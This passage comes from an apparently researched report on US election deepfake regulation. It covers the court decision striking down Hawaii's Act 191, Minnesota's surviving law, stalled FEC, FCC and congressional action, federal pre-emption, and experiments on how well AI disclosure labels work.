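The state argued that satire by definition fools no reasonable person, so the law didn't apply to the plaintiffs and neither had standing. Kohls had lost on this argument, but Judge Shanlyn Park rejected it. She noted that people have mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news and that fact-checking sites have reviewed their accuracy. State officials also never promised not to enforce the law against either plaintiff, and candidates and voter groups could still have sued even if officials had made that promise. The state also argued that O'Brien faced no threat because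 she had decided not to post. Park answered that courts allow a "hold your tongue and challenge now" approach so that people don't have to risk prosecution first.

### Why Act 191 failed

Park ruled on 30 January 2026, three days before the law's restrictions were due to resume. She found that strict scrutiny applied because Act 191 discriminated by content, which the state largely conceded, and by speaker, since it treated broadcasters and online services more leniently than people like O'Brien.

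The safe harbour for labelled fakes didn't help the state. Park followed a Ninth Circuit decision that applies strict scrutiny to any law compelling non-commercial speech, even a law meant only to inform. She also repeated the California judge's line that a label on satire would kill the joke. She did not discuss the Supreme Court decisions that upheld sponsor notices under a more lenient test. A state defending a disclosure law elsewhere could argue that courts should follow those decisions instead.

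Unlike California's AB 2839, Act 191 also covered fakes that helped a candidate, so on its face it didn't favour one viewpoint. But Park thought it would probably favour one in practice, because candidates don't sue over fakes that win them votes. If other judges agree, a legislature would have to change who can sue, as well as cover flattering fakes, to fully solve the viewpoint problem.

Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in the integrity of its elections. The state's experts cited research showing that deepfakes can reduce trust in news on social media, leave viewers uncertain about what is true and lead people to dismiss real evidence. They said the resulting confusion might also affect whether people vote and for whom. But Park noted that nothing in the record showed the legislature had considered an actual deepfake that affected an election, and that no research in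 the record clearly supported the legislature's claim that deepfakes cause election violence.

The law failed on narrow tailoring. Park named three alternatives that would restrict less speech:

- **Counterspeech.** The state's expert, like California's, doubted that corrections could keep up with deepfakes. The challengers' expert replied that written misinformation does the same, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread.
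- **Public education.** Both experts thought that better media literacy would help people recognise deepfakes. The state's expert objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban, and Park answered that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".
- **Existing law.** Hawaii already banned knowingly false information about when and how to vote or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state also conceded that defamation law reaches much of what Act 191 restricted, and it offered no evidence that these laws were inadequate.

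The existing-law point is the most damaging to the state, because the state had the burden of proof and didn't meet it. The finding on counterspeech is weaker. Judges aren't supposed to weigh competing evidence on summary judgment, as Park's order acknowledges, yet she called counterspeech a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence". Media literacy courses don't solve the timing problem either, because they can't be taught in the three days between a forged recording and the vote.

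Park also found the law far too broad. It covered anything made with "digital technology", which it didn't define, so it could cover even a trivial edit. It applied to distribution "by any means", and the state's lawyer conceded that this included a private message to one person. She found the law vague as well, because speakers had to guess the risk that a post would change votes, and officials could judge that risk according to their own politics.

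Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, called the decision an important victory for satiric commentary over an overly broad response to deepfakes in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026).

Park permanently barred state officials from enforcing Act 191. Hawaii didn't appeal, and it agreed to pay more than $118,000 of the challengers' legal fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented them. In July 2026 the state passed a law against using deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent, Axios reported. The law isn't specific to elections, so it may be easier to defend as protecting people's control over their own likeness. But it could still restrict satire, because a governor is unlikely to consent to an ad that mocks them.

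### Why Minnesota's law is still in force

A state law stays in force until a court blocks it or the legislature repeals it, and courts review it only if somebody with standing sues. Even then, judges avoid constitutional questions they don't need to decide. Kohls and Franson's lawyers told the Eighth Circuit that they wanted guidance on the First Amendment. Colloton answered that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" that a case doesn't require, so his ruling doesn't establish that the law is valid.

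The Minnesota challengers' choices added to the wait. After Provinzino refused the injunction, Franson could have sought a final judgment, where her delay would have mattered much less. But she and Kohls appealed and agreed to pause the case during the appeal. Colloton remarked that the case could probably have reached a final ruling in that year. In the Hawaii case, The Babylon Bee and O'Brien moved for summary judgment two months after filing and got a ruling in under eight months.

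The two Minnesota suits have also delayed each other. X's constitutional claims had to wait until Kohls's appeal ended, and Kohls's case has since been on hold for possible coordination with X's.

The federal circuit in which each case was brought also mattered. Hawaii is in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents required Park to accept a challenger's reading of a law if it was at least arguable. In Minnesota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, Provinzino interpreted the law herself and found that it did not cover Kohls. The Ninth Circuit also includes California and Montana, and a federal judge limited enforcement of Montana's law in September 2026. North Dakota and South Dakota, which passed their laws in 2025, are in the Eighth Circuit, so satirists there would probably have a stronger case if they sued early and presented an unlabelled video.

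This caution is defensible. Provinzino quoted the Supreme Court's warning that striking down a whole law on speculation can "short circuit the democratic process". A judge who waits for a real prosecution can see what the defendant posted, who believed it and how the state interprets the law. But waiting burdens people who obey a law that may be invalid, and elections pass in the meantime.

If a judge reaches the First Amendment question, Minnesota's law will share some weaknesses with the laws that courts have struck down. It depends on the content of speech, and it requires no actual harm. Minnesota can respond that its law punishes only people who intend to affect an election, while Hawaii's covered people who merely disregarded a risk. But nearly everyone who posts about a candidate in October hopes to affect the election, so the intent requirement may not exclude many people.

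A defendant prosecuted under the law could raise the First Amendment, and the court would have to address it. The county attorney whom Kohls and Franson sued told Judge Provinzino in 2024 that he wasn't investigating anybody under the law. She gave his statement no weight in deciding whether they had standing, because he could change his mind.

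## 2023 to 2026: the missing federal rule and the calls for campaign guardrails

A federal rule would have covered the 19 states without an election deepfake law, and it could have settled whether state labeling rules bind candidates for Congress. Two federal agencies considered writing one between 2023 and 2026, and members of Congress introduced several bills. But in June 2026 *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* noted that federal law still didn't regulate deepfake ads, and Congress had not acted by August.

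### The federal ban on impersonating a campaign

The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes two kinds of impersonation that the Federal Election Campaign Act already prohibits. A candidate or a candidate's agent may not purport to speak, write or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, for example by forging a letter in which a House opponent quits the race. The Act also bars anyone from falsely claiming to represent a candidate or party while asking for money, as a stranger would by collecting donations through a fake campaign website.

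Public Citizen asked the FEC for a rule stating that federal campaign law covers deliberately deceptive AI content. Its first petition failed on 22 June 2023, when the commissioners deadlocked over whether to invite public comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). Some commissioners doubted that the law gave them authority over AI ads. Public Citizen addressed those doubts in a second petition three weeks later, and this time the FEC invited comments and received more than 2,000. Fifty-two members of Congress asked for the rule and for mandatory notices on AI ads. In *REG 2023-02* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech, whose chairman, Bradley Smith, once led the FEC, asked the commissioners not to make the rule.

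On 19 September 2024 the FEC decided not to write a new rule and instead adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how it reads existing law. Two Democratic and two Republican commissioners had proposed the draft in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024). It describes the law's ban on fraud as "technology neutral", so the ban covers fraud committed with AI just as it covers fraud committed with a forged signature. The commissioners approved the interpretive rule 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by the AAPC, the political consultants' association, which adds that interpretive rules lack the force of law.

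Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, complained when the draft came out that the FEC was "prepared to punt on a simple request" (Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*). The complaint has some force, even though the interpretive rule might seem to give the group most of what it wanted. The rule establishes that this kind of fraud can involve AI, but not when a deepfake amounts to it.

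The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican who wanted to challenge Senator Jon Ossoff in Georgia, made a deepfake ad in which Ossoff appears to say that he has "only seen a farm on Instagram" (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026). Ossoff could argue that the ad purported to speak for him because a rival's campaign had attributed damaging words to him. Collins could answer that his campaign never claimed to have Ossoff's authority, especially if the ad named Collins as its sponsor. The FEC had said it would resolve such questions case by case.

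The ban has a larger gap for ads like the National Republican Senatorial Committee's Talarico deepfake. Its first part applies only to candidates and their agents, so it didn't cover the party committee unless the committee acted as a candidate's agent. Its second part applies only to fundraising.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC then lost its power to decide cases. It has six seats and needs at least four commissioners to approve enforcement. Two Republicans resigned in early 2025 and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. The FEC's lawyers told a court in the *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that the agency had lacked a quorum since 1 May 2025. Another Republican left five months after that date, and only two Democrats remained.

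Those two could still publish campaign finance reports. They couldn't investigate anyone, impose fines, write rules or give formal legal guidance, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Ossoff could have filed a complaint about the Collins video, but nobody could have ruled on it before the election.

In April 2026 FEC chair Broussard asked the Senate to confirm Trump's two Republican nominees, writing that six commissioners would be best "but we'll take four" (*Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, 2026). The nominations were still pending at the November election, and senators expected to vote on them on 7 December (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026). By then the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil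 penalties.

Confirming the nominees wouldn't guarantee decisions on deepfakes. The FEC needs four votes to act, so on a commission of two Democrats and two Republicans, any one member could block a case.

### The FCC's robocall ruling and its broadcast proposal

The FCC acted faster on a narrower problem. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as Peck explains. A robocall with such a voice is therefore illegal unless the recipient agreed to it beforehand. This applies whether or not the call is deceptive, so even a candidate who clones her own voice to read her own message needs the recipient's consent. The ruling doesn't cover fake voices in television ads.

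Ads were the subject of a proposal that the FCC approved in July 2024. The FCC's *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) would have applied to radio and television stations, cable operators and satellite services. The law firm Pillsbury describes what a station would have had to do:

- ask whether a political ad contained AI-generated content,
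- if it did, broadcast a notice just before or during the ad, and
- record the use of AI in the file it keeps on political advertising.

The proposal covered ads about issues as well as candidates. It didn't ban any ad.

The commissioners split 3–2 on party lines. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024), one of the two Republicans, linked the proposal to the Democratic National Committee and objected to new rules on political speech "at the eleventh hour". His argument about coverage, quoted in TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*, was better. The FCC's authority covers broadcast, cable and satellite but not streaming or social media, so an ad could carry a notice on television but not online. Carr thought this would leave voters more confused.

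The FEC's leaders disagreed about the plan. Its Republican chair, Sean Cooksey, wrote to the FCC that the plan would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction, and three days later Weintraub, then vice chair, wrote that the FCC could contribute useful expertise. Smith, the former FEC chair, compared the proposal to having the Federal Reserve regulate political ads because people buy them with money (Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024)). The comparison is a little unfair, since telecommunications law already includes rules on identifying who sponsors a political ad. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, also opposed the plan and cited the FCC's acknowledgement that AI can help small campaigns reach more people.

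Carr has since become the FCC's chairman, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

### What the bills in Congress would do

The bill closest to a state prohibition law is the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), which three Democrats and two Republicans introduced in March 2025. It would ban knowingly distributing a deceptive AI fake of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The ban would not be limited to a set period before an election. The depicted candidate could sue for damages and a court order against the fake, but would have to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence.

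The bill avoids some problems that courts found in California's AB 2839. Only the depicted candidate can sue, satire needs no label, and the ban applies to flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. Its definition is also better than the one in California's 2019 law because it covers videos with no original. A fake qualifies if it gives a different impression from the original recording or if it makes a reasonable person believe in speech or conduct that never happened. But like AB 2839, the bill requires no proof that the fake harmed anyone.

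The Senate Rules Committee approved an earlier version of the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in May 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), but that version never became law. The new version went to the same committee, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) lists no action after that.

Other members of Congress preferred labels. In 2024 Senators Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed requiring notices on political ads substantially generated by AI, with an exception for minor changes such as cropping and colour editing (Senator Lisa Murkowski's office's *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (2024)). Senator Deb Fischer, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, objected to both this bill and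 the proposed ban, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. On 23 July 2026, fifteen weeks before the midterms, five House Democrats introduced another labelling bill, the U.S. House's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026). The bill went to the Committee on House Administration.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) would instead amend the impersonation ban. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, announced it on 27 July. It would extend the ban from candidates and their agents to everyone, drop the requirement that the impersonation be damaging, and name AI as one possible means of impersonation. A party committee that made a deepfake of an opponent could then face a complaint.

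In *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Khanna said the bill would ban AI content that deceives the public about candidates. The bill's text seems narrower. It still prohibits misrepresenting oneself as acting for a candidate, so a committee that put its own name on a deepfake could make the same argument as Collins.

Senator Jeff Merkley and four other senators introduced a bill in June that focuses on voting itself. According to his office's *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), it would prohibit people from knowingly spreading false AI content, such as a wrong election date, to stop someone from voting. It would also ban deepfakes of election officials. The part on voting information resembles the narrower law that Mendez suggested to California. But Republican support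 is unlikely because the bill would also restrict how governments use federal databases to remove people from voter rolls, which is a separate and very partisan dispute. The bill went to the Rules Committee too.

Two broader bills had support from both parties or made more progress. One, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June, would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown hadn't licensed (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)). Because candidates rarely license deepfakes that attack them, the bill's effect on campaign ads would depend on its exemptions. The other, by two Democrats and a Republican, would make AI companies attach a visible label and a machine-readable record to what their systems generate (Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026)).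 Colorado asks campaigns for similar metadata, but putting the duty on AI companies would also cover anonymous users, as long as they use a complying company's system.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, this time with Democrats in control of both chambers.

### Whether federal campaign law overrides state labels

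If a US Senate candidate argues that federal campaign law overrides a state's AI label requirement, the state can reply that federal notices identify who paid for an ad but don't have to mention AI, so the label adds information that federal law doesn't require.

A state ban on forged recordings that give the wrong election day may be safer from pre-emption (displacement by federal law) than a labelling requirement, because the ban fits reasonably well among the voting offences that federal rules leave to the states. Disclosure laws may therefore be harder to defend against pre-emption than prohibitions, even though they are easier to defend under the First Amendment.

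A campaign could normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion before running an ad, but the FEC lacked the quorum to issue one.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act might weaken the state laws. It would become part of the federal campaign finance act, which can override state law. The bill preserves other remedies for candidates who sue, but no clause expressly protects state deepfake laws. If it passed, a Senate candidate in Colorado could argue that the federal ban had replaced Colorado's label rules.

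### Ads that stations have to run

Federal law also limits what a state can ask of broadcasters. After viewers complained about a US Senate candidate's ads, the Arizona television station 12 News explained in *No, media cannot censor candidate campaign ads* that stations must accept ads from legally qualified candidates and may not censor them, whatever they contain. It added that the FCC can revoke the licence of a station that refuses to sell a candidate time. The broadcast lawyer Oxenford (2022) notes in *NPR Story Says That You are Allowed to Lie* that the FCC doesn't decide whether candidates' ads are true.

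If a Senate candidate buys airtime for a deepfake of her opponent, federal law requires the station to run the ad even if its staff know the video is fake. A state that fined the station would be punishing it for obeying that law, but the state can still pursue the candidate.

The *2026 Guide to Political Broadcasting Rules* (2026), from the communications law firm Lerman Senter, tells stations to state in their written sales policies that candidates must comply with federal, state and local disclosure requirements. Stations can use this statement to remind campaigns about state AI labels, but it doesn't clearly entitle a station to reject a candidate's ad that lacks one.

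The rule protects only candidates' own ads, so a station can reject a deepfake from a party committee or an outside group. Social media companies can refuse any political ad.

### The Trump administration and state AI laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an order that sought to limit state regulation of AI. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that the FCC would also consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

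Neither step seems to have affected election deepfake laws before the midterms. Carr's announcement concerned AI models, but these laws mostly regulate people who make or distribute ads. Private challengers, not the federal government, brought the suits that defeated the California and Hawaii laws.

The more serious possibility was an act of Congress that broadly overrode state AI laws. Its supporters argued that different rules in every state burden companies and slow innovation, Biometric Update reported in May 2026. Public Citizen answered that such an act would cancel the state election laws and, without strong national protections, leave voters exposed. The supporters' argument is more persuasive for rules on building AI models than for rules on labeling election content, because campaigns already follow different election rules in each state.

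If the FCC tried to override state laws on its own, it could face an argument that Carr himself made. In 2024 he said Congress should decide what to do about AI in political ads, and cited *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, a Supreme Court decision that year that stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A state could cite the same decision against an FCC standard.

### Who asked for guardrails

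Public Citizen worked on state legislation while its federal petitions stalled, and helped write Michigan's law and several others, according to Jackson. Ilana Beller, who leads its state work, worried in July 2026 that voters were getting used to AI material while about 20 states had no law against deepfakes that might swing an election. Public Citizen also supported the AI Ads Act, along with four groups that work on elections or government ethics: the Campaign Legal Center, Common Cause, Protect Democracy and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington.

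In May 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants unanimously condemned "deceptive generative AI content" in campaigns as a breach of its code of ethics. The code is voluntary, and the statement didn't stop the national party ads of 2026. Strategists told Reuters that AI videos were persuasive and saved time and money, but that campaigns should use them ethically. Consultants who follow the code therefore give up a cheap tool competitors may still use.

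Days after Collins released his video, Ossoff's campaign told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes that fabricated an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters. Collins's campaign said it would be "at the forefront" of new tactics. Party doesn't fully explain these differences. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed California's 2024 laws, often posts deepfakes that mock Trump, and a Republican, Matthew Bierlein, co-sponsored Michigan's law with a Democrat, Penelope Tsernoglou. Bierlein credits the law with keeping his state's AI videos to obvious jokes. He may be right, but obvious jokes were also popular elsewhere.

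Platforms could do more than any single state, because their rules apply nationwide and the First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies. Meta and X label some AI-generated content, Reuters reported, but both have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner sent social media and AI companies nonbinding letters saying that voluntary promises were no longer enough and asking for visible safeguards (Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*).

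Opponents of new rules saw a political motive in the timing. The WSJ Free Expression opinion piece *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* noted that the two Democrats behind the AI Ads Act came from a state where AI videos had helped two unlikely Republican challengers. Carr had made a similar complaint about the FCC in 2024. A suspicious motive is a reason to be careful about who enforces a rule, even though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

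### Rules for AI or rules for deception

Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference. He told Jackson that voters typically don't notice labels, which he has studied in an experiment, and that political ads usually don't change what voters think of a candidate. He recommends rules against deception that apply whether someone used AI, Photoshop or an actor.

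This would remove some odd distinctions, such as Minnesota's law not covering human impressionists and Maryland's new offence not covering printed lies. It would also spare legislators from having to define AI. The best reason to treat AI separately is that it has changed the scale and speed of fakes, and perhaps their realism, as Brennen accepts.

A law against deception in general, however, restricts much more speech than a deepfake law does. Ohio's law on false campaign statements was also technology neutral, and it failed in court in 2016. Brennen's approach would have a better chance of surviving in court if a legislature confined it to narrow kinds of election deception, as Powers Gardner and Cleland propose.

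The AI Ads Act is closer to this approach than its name suggests, because it would extend the impersonation ban to "any person" and would cover a forged letter as well as a deepfake. The FEC also called its reading of the law technology neutral, but left the law's gaps in place.

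## 2024 to 2026: experiments on deepfakes and warning labels

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that voters will discount what an ad shows if they see a notice that it uses AI. UNC's *Influence of design elements and disclaimers on user assessment* was one of the first experiments on the question. When researchers registered it, they wrote in the public description that governments already required such notices on political ads but that nobody had tested them experimentally. The results came out in October 2024.

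### Michigan's and Florida's labels

Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and three co-authors showed about 1,000 people online ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. Some ads carried Michigan's label, which warns that the video was manipulated and depicts something that didn't happen. Others carried Florida's label, which mentions only generative AI, and the rest had no label. Participants then rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ads were.

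Up to 37 percent of participants didn't recall seeing a label, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Brennen told Marketplace that this partly explained why the labels' effects were "honestly pretty small" (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). The labels lowered participants' ratings of candidates from their own party or with no stated party, but not of candidates from the other party, whom they had already rated badly. Brennen thought the effect on a candidate's own side might matter more than its size suggests, because ads do more to raise money and turnout among supporters than to convert opponents.

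The results for attack ads surprised him most. Participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. Adding a label lowered the attacker's ratings but didn't change the target's. This is encouraging if the purpose of a label is to penalize campaigns for using AI, but it doesn't show that the label protected the target.

The result also gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off. A committee that expects a label to hurt its candidate will weigh that harm against the penalty for omitting it, which can be very small in Michigan. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), a study of real campaign material, found almost no disclosure of AI use.

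Privacy advocates and political consultants interpret the loss of trust differently. EPIC's *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* attributes it to the misleading content, not the label. That is fair when the ad is a forgery, since voters should think less of a campaign that fakes a confession. But the consultants' association, the AAPC, has evidence that the label can also hurt an honest ad. Its foundation made two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one using AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions and one without AI, and showed each with and without a generic label. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval fell sharply when the label appeared, and the label made viewers more sceptical even of the ad without AI. The consultants have an interest in lighter rules, but their experiment separates the effect of the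 label from the effect of the AI content, which EPIC's argument doesn't.

### Whether deepfakes deceive more than other fakes

Deepfake videos of an invented political scandal were about as convincing as text headlines or audio recordings of the same scandal, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Many deepfake laws, by contrast, treat a forged video as more dangerous than a forged quotation. The researchers made the videos with industry partners and a professional actor. The videos convinced more than 40 percent of a representative sample of Americans that the scandal had happened, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. They also made viewers think worse of the politician, by about as much as other fake news and negative campaign ads did.

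A smaller experiment with cheaper fakes had a similar result. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with text and synthetic audio among 443 people. The deepfakes made some viewers remember scandals that never happened, and in some cases reduced their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. But they weren't consistently more effective than text.

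These findings support the argument for rules that apply to deception regardless of the tool, because they suggest that a lie in a printed leaflet can do as much damage as one in a deepfake. They also count against Texas's decision to cover only video. Supporters of AI-specific laws can still point to the number of AI fakes, since an experiment that shows each person one fake doesn't account for volume. Video generators have improved since the researchers made these fakes, so the finding that video is no more effective than other formats may be out of date.

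Deepfakes may confuse viewers as often as they deceive them. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an early experiment with a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Viewers of deceptively edited versions were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than viewers of the full video, which reveals the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure.

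### Warnings that viewers believe

A warning label could fail because viewers miss it, don't believe it, or believe it but still let the fake affect their judgement. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) looked for the third kind of failure in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

The first two used a forgery much like the ones election deepfake laws are meant to cover. American participants watched what looked like a secret recording of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible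 to say) to +3 (definitely yes).

In the first experiment, which had 175 participants, the average rating was 0.87 among people who had read the warning and −0.40 in the control group. Of the 75 people who read the warning, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake. Those 52 also gave an average rating of 0.87, and 28 of them said they thought Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video.

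The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a group that saw the deepfake without a warning. That group's average was 2.14, compared with 0.62 for people who read the specific warning and −0.29 for the control group. The warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a fake video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat and had similar results. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the confession.

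The finding about believers is easy to overinterpret. Clark and Lewandowsky seem to have counted people as believers if they answered "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake, and someone that unsure can reasonably give the confession some weight. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each in the second experiment. And because Carter was a fictional man in a fictional scandal, some participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

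A larger study has since confirmed that warnings only partly work. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments in Britain, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash and then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some read a warning that the content was "likely to be false". The warning accounted for roughly 13 percent of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second, but people who read it still thought the politician guiltier than did people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Even combined with the warning, this information removed only about half of the video's effect.

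The fake video in that study damaged a politician without depicting him. Colorado's law covers depictions of candidates and office holders, so a campaign there could probably run a similar video without a label.

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that governments should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. Their results help the case for prohibition laws like Maryland's, since a label that leaves a third or more of the damage in place is a poor substitute for keeping the forgery away from voters. But when judges in California and Hawaii suggested alternatives to those states' laws, they proposed fact-checks and public education, which go beyond a one-line warning.

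The evidence on fuller corrections is mixed. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which standard fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation. But *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reports a follow-up with 300 people that found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories after they had been told the truth. A thorough explanation may undo effects that a warning can't, but a campaign can't make voters listen to one.

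### One label and 100,000 viewers

Suppose 100,000 people watch a forged bribery confession that carries the required label, and 37 percent of them miss the label. Even if the 63,000 who noticed it all dismissed the video, the other 37,000 would see the video as though it had no label.

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment suggests how far below that maximum the real effect might be. Without a warning, 86.5 percent of viewers judged Carter guilty because of the deepfake. With the specific warning, 47.1 percent did. Applying those rates to the 100,000 viewers gives the following result:

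| | Viewers | Share who believe the confession | Number who believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label on the video | 100,000 | 86.5% | 86,500 |
| Label, and the viewer notices it | 63,000 | 47.1% | about 29,700 |
| Label, but the viewer misses it | 37,000 | 86.5% | about 32,000 |

With the label, about 61,700 people believe the confession instead of 86,500. That reduction of roughly 25,000 is a real benefit, but it is much less than 63,000.

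This is only an illustration, because it combines two very different experiments, one with a label on an ad and the other with a separate warning that participants read before the video. The 37 percent is also the highest figure reported for people who didn't recall a label, and some of them may have noticed it and then forgotten. But people paid to watch an ad probably watch more closely than people scrolling on a phone, so the share who miss a label in a campaign could easily be higher.

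The calculation supports rules on a label's size and duration, such as Michigan's and Florida's, over laws like Oregon's that leave the format to the campaign. In the consultants' study, many viewers missed the label in small type, while larger type reduced trust more. But the most noticeable labels are also the hardest to defend in court, as California found with its notice for parodies. A state could defend its rule more easily if it could show that the required label is the smallest one most viewers notice, but these experiments don't establish that size.

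### How the wording changes belief

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared different label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Some posts had no label. Participants said whether they would share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

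Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. An effect of 0.25 is modest and would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to around its 40th percentile for belief.

In the first experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while one stating that the media was "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" reduced it by 0.27. The difference was barely statistically significant. In the second experiment, a milder label describing the image as "edited or digitally altered" worked no better than one mentioning AI, which suggests that the stronger label in the first experiment worked better because it implied dishonesty. The largest reduction, 0.34, came from a label that mentioned AI and added that the image could mislead people.

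For a forged confession, this favours Michigan's election-law notice over Florida's. But in the Marketplace interview, Brennen said that people who saw Michigan's wording generally attributed the ad to ordinary video editing and didn't assume that AI was involved. A state that wants voters to know both that the confession is forged and that AI was used would need a longer notice that says both.

Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. This matters when a video spreads through reposts, because each repost can reach people who never saw the original ad.

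Those experiments used only misleading images, so they couldn't show how a label affects accurate material. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, which studied 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false, and even when a human had written it. Participants assumed that AI had produced the whole story.

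This is a problem for laws that require a label on any substantial use of AI, like Michigan's campaign finance law. If a candidate puts a true statement about her voting record over an AI-made sunrise, the label may make people doubt the statement. Narrower laws, which require labels only on deceptive fakes, mostly avoid this problem. But according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, participants in the New York University experiment liked that approach least, and people in both parties preferred a label whenever an ad used AI, even harmlessly.

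In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, which in the 2025 preprint included drug imports and college athletes' pay. Nearly everyone believed the labels about who or what had written the messages, but the labels didn't make the messages less persuasive. This doesn't contradict the other results, because knowing that AI wrote an argument for importing cheaper drugs doesn't make the argument better or worse, whereas a video of a confession loses its value as evidence if the confession never happened.

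Labels may also affect how people judge unlabelled material. Spearing and colleagues cite research suggesting that when some misleading posts carry labels, people assume the rest are accurate. They also cite research in which warnings about AI made people distrust everything. If the first effect is stronger, a disclosure law that honest campaigns obey and forgers ignore could make an unlabelled forgery more convincing.

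### The liar's dividend

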